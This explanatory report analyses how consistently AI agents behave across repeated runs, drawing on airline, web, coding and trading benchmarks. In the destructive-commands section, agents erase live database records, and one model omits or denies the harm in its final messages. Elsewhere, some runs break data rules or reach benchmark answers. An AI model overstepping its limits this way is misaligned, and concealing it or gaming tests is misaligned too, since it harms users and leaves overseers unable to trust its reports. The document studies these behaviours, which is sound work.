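Averaging three readings of each text lowered the rerun baseline, but the summary still changed the decision about four times as often as rereading did. The 7.0 percent baseline for filings combines two models with very different rates. Its standard deviation implies about 11 percent for one and 3 percent for the other, and Klement gives the 11 percent as Gemini's. Yet summaries changed similar shares of their decisions, 33.0 percent for Gemini and 29.9 percent for Claude, so a model can be consistent on the full text and still often reach a different decision from a summary.

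The summaries kept only about 4 percent of the text, so their effect comes partly from lost information. Comparisons and caveats made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but 9 percent in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back into summaries that had changed a decision, the original decision returned in 37 percent of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts instead restored it in 16 to 19 percent. A prompt to keep figures in context reduced the share of changed decisions for filings from 31.5 to 21.2 percent.

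Lee and colleagues held each summary fixed while the two models reread it, so they did not measure how much a second summary by the same model would differ from the first. An agent that writes a new summary on every run has that variation in addition to the variation it would show when rereading a fixed summary.

### When a different answer is right

An agent should change its decision when new wording would change a careful person's decision. For example, an airline's bereavement policy may apply if a customer adds that a relative has died, but dropping the capital letters from a request should not affect the outcome. Counting changed answers does not distinguish these cases, so a tester first has to judge whether the rewording kept the same meaning.

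It is hard to reword a task without changing its meaning. In one of Raj and colleagues' examples, a request for the colour codes of "navy, purple and maroon" becomes "navy blue, purple, and burgundy" in the supposedly equivalent version. Maroon and burgundy have different codes, so an agent that returned a different code for the second request would be following its instructions, but the comparison would count it as inconsistent.

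The household study shows that making an agent less sensitive to its input has a drawback. When the researchers added a note that people often change their answer to the risk question, most models relied less on that answer. But the models then told clients who had refused all risk to hold an average of 22 percent of their assets in stocks, compared with 4 percent without the note. This might correct the error if a client had ticked the wrong box, but it overrode the clear wish of any client who meant the answer.

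Asking the client about the changed answer worked better. In a scripted test, a one-level change in the answer moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. This fell to 1.9 points when the adviser asked and the client said the change was a mistake. When the client said it was deliberate, the models responded slightly more strongly than they had without asking. The scripted replies were unambiguous, and real clients may be less clear.

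### Why more runs do not remove a wording effect

Repeating a request gives a better estimate of how the agent responds to that wording, but does not change how it responds. If the refund agent approves 60 percent of formal requests and 70 percent of casual ones, ten thousand runs of each will give approval rates very close to 60 and 70 percent. More runs reduce the random error in each rate, but not the 10-point difference between them.

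In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), researchers calculated how often models chose each option over eight trials on three sets of questions. When they repeated the procedure with unchanged prompts, the rates moved by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Adding a single sentence that favoured one option moved them by 12.3 to 17.7 points. When Nandi's team removed randomness from the sampling by setting the temperature to zero, the swing between a household's two risk answers changed by no more than 0.6 points for any model.

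A majority vote can even widen the gap between the two wordings. With five runs per request, the refund agent's approval rate would rise from 60 to 68 percent for the formal wording and from 70 to 84 percent for the casual one, so the gap would grow from 10 points to about 15.

To average out the effect of wording, the airline has to vary the wording. It could use a model to rewrite each request in several ways, then run the agent on every version and combine the decisions. This costs more than a single run, and the rewriting model might change a request's meaning as well as its wording, for example by turning a date of travel into a date of purchase.

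## Rerunning general agent benchmarks across model generations

Newer models complete more tasks, but their runs do not necessarily agree more often. Rabanser and colleagues gave the same tasks to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, and concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They presented the final version of the study at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores.

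### The two benchmarks

GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant with a web browser, a code interpreter and a file reader. In one, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the latest census. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest six or more. Each has one short answer that the agent's reply must match. People typically get more than 90 percent right. The study used 165 of these questions.

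τ-bench puts the agent at an airline's service desk. It chats with a customer, played by another language model, and can look up and change bookings in a database, subject to a written policy. A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state, whatever route the agent took. The study's 26 airline tasks exclude 24 faulty ones, which Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench describes. In some, the answer key required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy did not allow it to cancel. An agent that obeyed the policy would fail such a task in every run, which lowers its accuracy but counts as perfect consistency.

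Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench in 2024. *Tau-Bench* reports that their best model, GPT-4o, solved 35.2 percent of the original airline tasks and 61.2 percent of a second set about an online shop. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was about 25 percent. That figure would have been 2 percent if GPT-4o had had the same chance of success on every task, and 61 percent if each task had always had the same outcome.

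### How the study tested each agent

Rabanser and colleagues planned to run each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They then repeated the tasks under three kinds of change. First, they had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, so that the Eiffel Tower question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". Second, they changed the format of the data and tools, such as field names and date styles. Third, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20 percent of tool calls. The robustness score for each change is the agent's accuracy with the change divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.

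Most models scored close to 1 on faults, but the test was milder than the 20 percent suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries usually succeed, so the agent has to deal with a failure in only about 2 percent of calls.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100, which gave a score for predictability. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

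### Scores for old and new models

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave a task zero unless all its runs agreed, so the score was the share of tasks whose runs all agreed. The researchers reported scores from 30 to 75 percent in their essay on the preprint. The corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

The table compares the oldest model in the study with two recent ones from OpenAI. The figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its τ-bench pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The table leaves out the study's results for GPT-5.2 in a reasoning mode.

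| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Consistency of action types | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| **τ-bench** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
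| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Consistency of action types | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The τ-bench figures for these models fit three runs per task, although the paper specifies five. GPT-5.5's 79.5 percent matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three runs of 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs) rounds to that figure. With three runs per task, the consistency scores are enough to work out how many of the 26 tasks had mixed results and roughly how the others went.

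| Tasks on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in all three runs | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Failed in all three runs | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

If an airline replaced Claude 3 Haiku with GPT-5.5, its agent would handle far more requests correctly every time. The number it handled correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others would hardly change. Both numbers matter to the airline, but outcome consistency reflects only the second.

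### Why weak agents can look consistent

On GAIA, outcome consistency was much lower for the two recent models than for Claude 3 Haiku. This is partly a product of the measure, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few successes that can vary between runs. The lowest possible score is 0.55 at Claude 3 Haiku's 12.9 percent accuracy and 0.07 at GPT-5.5's 62.8 percent, however the successes are spread across tasks and runs.

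The most accurate agents do not have this problem. The top four on GAIA answered between 68 and 80 percent of questions correctly and scored 0.83 or 0.84, about the same as Claude 3 Haiku. If chance agreement is calculated from each agent's own success rate, Claude 3 Haiku scores about 0.64, GPT-5.5 about 0.57 and the most accurate agent about 0.76. By that measure, only some agents have improved on Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest. These recalculated scores are still inflated by the small number of runs.

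The same effect complicates another of the study's findings, that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs can vary more. But smaller models also fail more often, which raises the lowest consistency score they can get. The researchers noticed a similar pattern within GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder questions, probably because they nearly always got them wrong.

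The actions support their explanation better, because the trajectory scores do not depend on whether a run succeeds. One agent that answered 25.7 percent of GAIA questions correctly scored 0.89 for action types and 0.76 for their order. The most accurate agent scored lower on both, at 0.82 and 0.61.

### The same actions in a different order

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding about trajectories was that agents chose similar types of action across runs but varied the order, a pattern they call "what but not when". Every agent in the study scored higher for consistency in the types of action than in their order.

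The study's definitions at least partly guarantee this result, because two runs with different mixes of actions also differ as sequences, and the order score can never exceed the score for types. Only the size of the gap between the two scores is informative. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 0.07 on τ-bench and 0.18 on GAIA, so order varied a good deal more when the agent was searching the web than when it was following an airline's procedures.

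The change over time also differs between the benchmarks. The order score rose on τ-bench, from 0.61 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.82 for GPT-5.5, but stayed at about 0.54 on GAIA. The cost of a run was also harder to predict on GAIA. GPT-5.5's resource score was 0.61 there, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 50 percent of the average, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench, which corresponds to about 17 percent.

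### Reworded tasks

Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded request in τ-bench's airline tasks still leads to one of a few valid sequences of actions, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different search, and the error then grows.

GPT-5.2's score of 0.73 on GAIA means that its accuracy fell by about 9 points when the questions were reworded. If both versions had five runs per question, that drop is about five times what run-to-run noise would typically produce. Its score of 0.87 on τ-bench is much weaker evidence, because the loss of about 8 points, or two tasks out of 26, is close to the most that noise alone would usually cause. The score is also capped at 1, which hides any gains from rewording, so random variation can only lower it.

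The ratio makes the improvement since 2024 look larger than it is in points. On GAIA, the ratio was 0.66 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.91 for GPT-5.5. But rewording lowered Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy by only about 4 points, because its accuracy was already low, and GPT-5.5's by about 6. The newer model kept a larger share of its correct answers but lost at least as many.

### Whether reliability really lags

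Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rose from 17 percent for Claude 3 Haiku to 71 percent for GPT-5.5, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.84. These increases are not directly comparable because reliability had much less room to rise. The error rate fell by about two-thirds, while reliability's shortfall from a perfect score fell by about half. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw scores.

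None of that gain came from consistency, which was 0.72 for both models. Predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.96. Higher accuracy probably explains some of the rise in predictability. An agent that always claimed to be 100 percent confident would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise if it simply got more tasks right. The researchers say they designed their measures not to rise automatically with accuracy, but the predictability measure can.

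The sampling settings may have put newer models at a disadvantage. Six of the 15 agents used reasoning models, which ran at their suppliers' default settings because their temperature could not be adjusted. Four of those six date from November 2025 or later, while only one of the five models from 2024 was a reasoning model. Some of the variation in the newer agents may therefore come from sampling randomness that the study turned off for most of the older ones. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because reasoning models were generally more reliable, though they had no clear advantage in consistency on τ-bench. Companies that buy a model with fixed settings will still encounter the variation, whatever its cause.

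Some of the variation came from τ-bench's simulated customer and from the live web pages that GAIA agents browse. Both could lower the consistency scores of old and new models, so they give more reason to doubt the absolute level of those scores than the trend across model generations.

A more serious limit is that the study used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its prompts) for each benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with a specialised scaffold and 33 percent with the general one used in the GAIA tests, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page. With a third scaffold, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, and after corrections to the grading, the model did so well that the team declared the benchmark solved, according to Princeton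 University's *HAL* page. These results measure accuracy, and nobody knows how much changing the scaffold would affect consistency. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Faults in a scaffold can also distort consistency directly. While preparing the final version, the team found that GAIA agents could access the correct answers through a file on the test machine or copies of the benchmark online. The agents also failed every task with an Excel file because a piece of software was missing, which made them look perfectly consistent on those tasks. The team has fixed these problems.

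Finally, τ-bench's 26 airline tasks are too few to show whether consistency improved slightly, improved substantially or stayed the same. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of them, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 9 to 38 percent. Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven, or 27 percent, well inside that range. GAIA has enough questions to show that GPT-5.5's results varied more than Claude 3 Haiku's, although the measure favours the weaker model.

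The tracker's newest model is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so these scores do not cover models released in the second half of the year, and the trend could have changed since then. In their essay, the researchers say they do not expect reliability to improve at a constant rate, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years.

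### Would enough accuracy solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues have another reply to the objection that reliability will follow from accuracy. They argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so there will always be failures to examine.

The point about harder benchmarks is true of research but less relevant to a business, because an airline's refund requests do not get harder when a new benchmark appears. An agent could eventually become accurate enough to handle them. GPT-5.5 already solved about 70 percent of the 26 airline tasks in all three runs.

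However, the same results support the researchers' broader concern. Between 77 and 87 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's failed runs were on tasks it failed every time, so an airline could have found most of the problem tasks by testing each one once. For GPT-5.5, the figure was between 38 and 56 percent. The newer agent failed far less often, but a larger share of its failures were on tasks it had also solved, where a single successful test would have missed the problem. GPT-5.5 had only 16 failed runs, so this difference is a reason to test more tasks but does not yet establish a pattern.

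## Repeated runs on software tasks

Software tasks are well suited to studying repeated runs. A tester can start every run from an identical copy of the code and judge success with automatic tests that the agent never sees. Most software benchmarks have no simulated customer or live web page to add variation. The runs often last dozens of steps, so small differences can grow.

### SWE-bench Verified

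The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a report of a bug or missing feature and the project's code as it was before the maintainers addressed the report. The agent edits the code and submits its changes as a patch, which is then checked with hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others already pass and should still pass afterward. A patch must pass them all, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

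According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI does each run in a separate container, an isolated copy of the system, with no network access and with the project's later history deleted so that the agent can't look up the human fix. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. Such tasks could make an agent look inconsistent when the inconsistency came only from the test.

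The benchmark is now too easy for the newest models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a top score of 97 percent in September 2026, up from about 81 percent in February. At 97 percent, a model fails 15 tasks per run, and the standard deviation of its score between runs cannot exceed 0.8 points. *SaltBench* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 15 tasks from the benchmark under two control conditions. The model solved the same 13 each time, and the researchers dropped the benchmark.

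High scores may also reflect memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results in February 2026, after engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent), such as tests that require a function name the task never mentions. OpenAI judged these 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. It also found that models from three companies could recite some of the human fixes or task descriptions. A model that solves 485 of the 500 tasks must solve at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Either such models remember details of the fixes, or they guess what the tests require, or the review was too strict.

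Memorisation can also hide run-to-run variation. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) looks for memorised solutions by assuming that they stay the same across sessions, while solutions a model works out vary. An agent could therefore give consistent results on these public tasks but vary on a company's private code. How much this matters is uncertain, since *BenchChecker* (2026) found that the effect of contamination on scores fell from 42.5 percent for models released in 2023 to 5.2 percent for those released in 2025.

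Current agents' results still vary a lot between runs on harder tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code scaffold three times on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. The agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 all three times.

### How far a single score can move

Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents 60,000 times on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures. Over ten runs, an agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent.

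Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and it could lower the average score. DeepSWE-Preview's average in the researchers' own scaffold fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. Pairs of its runs typically first differed at the 5th token at a temperature of 1 and at the 56th token at zero, so removing random sampling delayed the difference but did not prevent it.

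In two runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the web framework Django. Its output matched for 93 tokens, until it wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. This pair does not prove that the difference in wording caused the different results.

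Suppose a team changes its agent's instructions, runs the benchmark once before and once after, and sees the score rise from 31 to 33 percent, or from 155 solved tasks to 165. Bjarnason and colleagues use these scores as an example of a gain that could be luck. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two runs of an unchanged agent has a standard deviation of:

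1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points

A useless change would therefore appear to add two points or more about 17 percent of the time. If the team tried five useless changes and compared each with the same original run, at least one would appear to add that much about 44 percent of the time.

With nine runs of each version, the number given earlier for a two-point gain, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.7 points. The steadiest agent in the study would need two runs of each version, and the most variable would need 13. The researchers also recommend reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the average. With its better scaffold, DeepSWE-Preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks in an average run, 52.9 percent at least once in five runs, and 15.5 percent in all five.

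A company that cares about one task, not 500, may need even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They paired three agents with two models each and ran every pairing 52 times. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight as more likely to be delayed than a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. Scores from the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

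### Patches that fail in every run

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) examined whether coding agents keep failing on the same tasks. The study used 1,750 runs on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five projects. In 1,000 of those runs, four models each attempted every task five times at a temperature of 0.5.

| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
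|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that submitted a patch | 97% | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| Runs whose patch passed the tests | 65% | 44% | 50% | 18% |
| Tasks with five patches and no pass | 7 | 19 | 4 | 33 |
| Share of all failed runs that were on those tasks | 40% | 68% | 16% | 80% |

Ranking the models only by submitted patches would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini solved more tasks. Mehta credits Gemini with failing honestly, because it often submitted nothing. But in Mehta's example, Gemini reread the same files until it reached the 250-step limit, rather than deciding to abstain.

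GPT-5 failed 139 of its 250 runs, and 95 of those failures were on the 19 tasks it never solved. Another attempt at those tasks would probably fail too. The other 44 failures were on the 31 tasks it solved at least once, where a retry could help. At least 11 of those 31 tasks must have had mixed results, because a task solved at least once in five runs can have at most four failures. For GPT-5, this contradicts Mehta's statement that on "almost every task" the five runs either all passed or all failed.

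An agent that fails a task on every run is consistently wrong only if it makes the same mistake each time. Mehta argues that agents do repeat their mistakes, because failed patches for the same task were far more similar than patches for different tasks. For GPT-5, the text similarity was 0.27 within a task and 0.01 between tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison is weak, since any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same part of the program. Mehta also reports an average similarity of 0.29 across runs for all of GPT-5's patches. If the two figures use the same measure, GPT-5's repeated failures were no more alike than its patches in general.

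Individual cases are more convincing. In one task, the correct repair was to stop the astronomy library Astropy from automatically converting certain arrays that users add to a table. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it instead, and GPT-5 made the same mistake. OpenAI found that a related Claude model, Opus 4.5, could quote from memory the code that the human fix had removed, so a model may miss a fix even when a related model is familiar with it.

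Faulty tasks may explain some of the repeated failures. If the faults OpenAI found were as common in Mehta's sample as in the full benchmark, about eight of the 50 tasks would have them. Eight tasks went unsolved by every model in every run. The match could be a coincidence, but a bad test, like a faulty answer key in τ-bench, can make a correct agent look consistently wrong. Mehta accepts that the tests are imperfect.

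In the remaining 750 runs, Mehta asked agents to explain the bug before editing or to write a failing test first, but these instructions changed success rates by less than two points. Mehta also gave the agents ten tasks in which the code already contained the human fix, along with the original bug report. Every model edited this already correct code in 60 to 90 percent of runs. The bug report was misleading, but an agent could have run the program and found that the bug was already fixed.

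### One task and many tasks

An agent might take the same approach each time it attempts one task but work quite differently on the next. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) tried to separate consistency within a task from consistency across tasks, using 9,191 public records of six agents repairing software.

A separate statistical model was trained to predict whether a run had succeeded, using 12 numbers that described the run. These included its length, how often it hit errors, and the shares of steps spent searching, editing and testing. Given one successful and one failed run, the model rated the successful one higher 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

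Next, they used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction into 12 contributions, one per feature. For example, a run's short length might raise its predicted chance of success, and its many errors might lower it. The contributions add up to the difference between the run's prediction and the average prediction, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success). They trained the predictor on four-fifths of the records at a time and applied it to the rest, so that they never explained a run using a predictor trained on it.

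Finally, they compared the lists of contributions in pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. With only two features, contributions of (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1) have a similarity of 1, while (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.6, −0.2) have a similarity of −1. They averaged the similarities over all of an agent's runs to measure its consistency across tasks. To measure its consistency within a task, they averaged the similarities within each task that had at least three runs, and then averaged the results over tasks.

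| Agent | Success rate | Across tasks | Within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 (four tasks only) |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 26% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 17% | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 15% | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Banerjee and Raichura conclude that the Llama agents behaved fairly similarly when they repeated a task but had no stable strategy across tasks. Only the size of the gap between the within-task and cross-task scores is informative, because its direction is expected. If both averages gave the same tasks equal weight, the within-task score could be lower only by chance. Runs on different tasks differ for all the reasons that repeated runs do, and also because the tasks differ.

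Feature attribution shows which features the predictor relied on for a particular run, and it puts step counts and error rates on a common scale. It does not show why the agent acted as it did, or that a feature caused success. Long runs may predict failure only because hard tasks take longer, and making an agent stop early would not make those tasks easier. The 12 numbers also don't capture what the agent was trying to do. If an agent follows the same plan on an easy task and a hard one, the features may contribute in opposite directions for the short run and the long run, making them look like different strategies.

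The large difference between the Claude and Llama agents also depends on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 numbers directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, with no clear divide. They take this to suggest that the attributions contain information that is missing from the raw numbers, but acknowledge that the predictor may partly have learned to recognise each agent. All the Llama agents used the same scaffold, so the scaffold could explain part of the gap. The agents date from 2024 and early 2025.

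### When a retry is enough

If the tests catch a bad patch, the developer usually loses only time and money. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive runs on a coding task generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In Mehta's study, keeping the best of three attempts raised Claude's success rate from 65 to 74 percent and GPT-5's from 44 to 58, at about three times the cost. But Mehta identified the best attempt using the benchmark's hidden tests, which a developer repairing a new bug doesn't have.

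Choosing by score alone can select runs that broke the rules. In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, for example by training on the file reserved for evaluation, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. Picking three runs at random and keeping the top scorer would select one of the 10 about 7 percent of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that rejecting such runs, then keeping the best of three, still reliably improved the result.

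Many faulty patches also pass the tests. For each patch that passed SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-Proof* (2026) had an automated auditor look for a new test that the human fix would pass and the patch would fail. It found one for 26.8 percent of the patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes another project whose stronger tests rejected 20 percent of the patches that had passed before (2,184 of 11,041). Some of the rejected patches may be valid, because a new test can require an unimportant detail of the human fix. That project found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them before its main count.

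These counts do not show how often the same agent writes a sound patch in one run and a faulty patch that still passes the tests in the next. No one appears to have published a measurement of this. The rate would matter to a developer because a faulty patch that passes the tests looks as good as a sound one, so nothing prompts the developer to run the agent again.

### Destructive commands

If an agent deletes a file during a benchmark, the tester can restore it by starting a new container, but a company may not be able to restore a deleted live database. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) provide some repeated-run evidence on such actions in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 simulated scenarios, not all of them about software, and ran each scenario three times with each of five models. They also ran versions without the hazard blamed for the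 incident. The models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it.

One scenario is based on an incident in July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change anything. In the simulation, the agent has to fix a bug in a demonstration program whose tests use the live database. If it runs the tests to check its fix, which is normally good practice, it erases 1,206 records. The models did this in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records were left intact in all 15 runs.

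To see how much chance affected outcomes, the researchers repeated 15 of the scenarios 30 times each with GPT-5.6 Luna. The outcome varied between runs in six of the 15. In one of those six, the agent had caused harm in one of its three original runs and did so in 12 of the 30 repeats. At that 40 percent rate, a tester who ran the scenario three times would see no harm 22 percent of the time. Even 30 harmless runs are compatible with a true harm rate of almost 10 percent.

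Wang and colleagues also took 208 harmful runs, returned each model to the moment just before its first harmful step, and let it choose again five times. Only 14 runs were slips, meaning that the model repeated the harm in fewer than three of the five new choices. In most runs, the model had already reached a situation in which it would usually do the same thing again, though a fresh start might have avoided that situation. The 208 runs seem to come mainly from scenarios in which the model usually caused harm, which would make slips look rarer than they are.

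The scenarios simulate incidents that people chose to report, so their rates do not measure the risk on an ordinary working day. The scaffold may also affect the rates. Neither OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 erased any records in three runs each of the Replit scenario.

Retrying a task gives the agent another chance to do damage. If each run has a 2 percent chance of erasing a database, five runs have about a 10 percent chance of erasing it at least once. The agent may not tell the user about the damage. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

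## Repeated backtests and financial analyses

A backtest lets a tester restart a trading agent under the same conditions, much as a fresh copy of the code does for a coding agent. It replays past prices and news. On each simulated day, the software shows the agent what traders could have known by then, fills its orders at recorded prices and updates its account. The recorded prices do not react to the agent's orders, so the market is the same in every run.

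A company can run several copies of an agent side by side in a live market, but it cannot add another once the trading period is over. Jackson Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, points out that a model released next year can never trade on the days that today's live rankings cover.

Rerunning a backtest does not reveal a fault that affects every run. In Wang's 2026 data, a simple rule that traded on company news seemed to earn 0.32 percent per trade when the software matched headlines to prices by date. This let the rule trade at the 4 p.m. closing price on news from later that evening. With the correct timing, it lost 0.07 percent per trade. A model may also remember the period being tested. Without market data, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly guessed in 75 percent of cases whether a stock had risen or fallen over a given 20-day period in 2022. Runs may therefore agree because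 the model remembers past prices, which will not help it predict future ones.

Repeatability matters to financial firms because, according to Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, existing oversight assumes that an approved version of their software will do the same thing with the same inputs until someone deliberately changes it. They list ten kinds of evidence that a reviewer of a trading agent would want. Of these, studies least often record reruns on identical inputs.

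### Trading Bitcoin five times

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models an account that could hold either Bitcoin or cash. For each day of 2025, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and common indicators such as moving averages, and answered buy, hold or sell. Buying put all the money into Bitcoin, selling moved it all into cash, and trades cost nothing. Each model ran five times at temperature zero and five times at 0.7.

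Gemini 3 Pro was the least consistent. At temperature zero, any two of its runs chose the same action on only 36 to 48 percent of days. One run lost nearly half its money while others stayed close to break-even.

| Model | Daily agreement, temperature 0 | Daily agreement, temperature 0.7 | Days without unanimity, temperature 0 | Returns, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 88% | 40% | −20% to +5% |
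| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 81% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 68% | 54% | −40% to +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78–79% | 71% or 79% | 66% | −30% to +10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76–77% | 73% | 88% | −40% to −10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 59% | 96% | nearly −50% to about 0% |

(The paper gives two different figures for Claude at 0.7.)

The table lists Gemini 3 Pro at 61 percent rather than 36 to 48 percent because the paper seems to mix two measures. It describes the other models' figures as agreement between pairs of runs, but they match, or nearly match, its more generous daily score. Some are too high to be pairwise rates. Whenever five runs are not unanimous, at least four of the ten pairs disagree. GPT-5.2's runs were not unanimous on 40 percent of days, so at most 84 percent of its pairs agreed, which is below the 88 percent given for it. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's 36 to 48 percent with Gemini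 3 Flash's 85 percent therefore exaggerates the gap, although Pro is still clearly the least consistent on the daily score.

Frequent holding inflates all these scores. GPT-5.2 held on about 80 percent of days, like the trading agent in the earlier kappa example, so its runs would agree about 66 percent of the time by chance. Even if its pairs of runs agreed the full 84 percent of the time, their chance-corrected agreement would be only 0.53. Grok traded more often, and its chance-corrected agreement is at most about 0.4.

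Agreement on actions is also a poor guide to agreement on positions. Suppose one run buys on the first day of a month, another does not, and both choose "hold" for the remaining 29 days. They choose the same action 97 percent of the time, yet one owns Bitcoin all month and the other owns none. If the first run invested its whole account and the price falls by 20 percent, they end 20 points apart. If each trade were limited to a tenth of the account, they would end only 2 points apart. Runs can also choose different actions and keep the same position, because "buy" has the same effect as "hold" when the account is already fully invested in Bitcoin. Comparing the days on which each run owned Bitcoin would avoid both problems.

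DeepSeek's runs agreed much more in their actions at temperature zero than at 0.7, but their returns varied more. Returns ranged from −40 to +10 percent at temperature zero, compared with −30 to −10 percent at 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that one early difference can cascade into different decisions later. However, the prompt they describe contained market data without the agent's position or past trades. If that description is complete, all five runs received the same prompt on each day, and an early trade could change how much money a run had but not its later decisions. The test would then amount to about 365 separate decisions, each repeated five times.

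### Stock portfolios and random seeds

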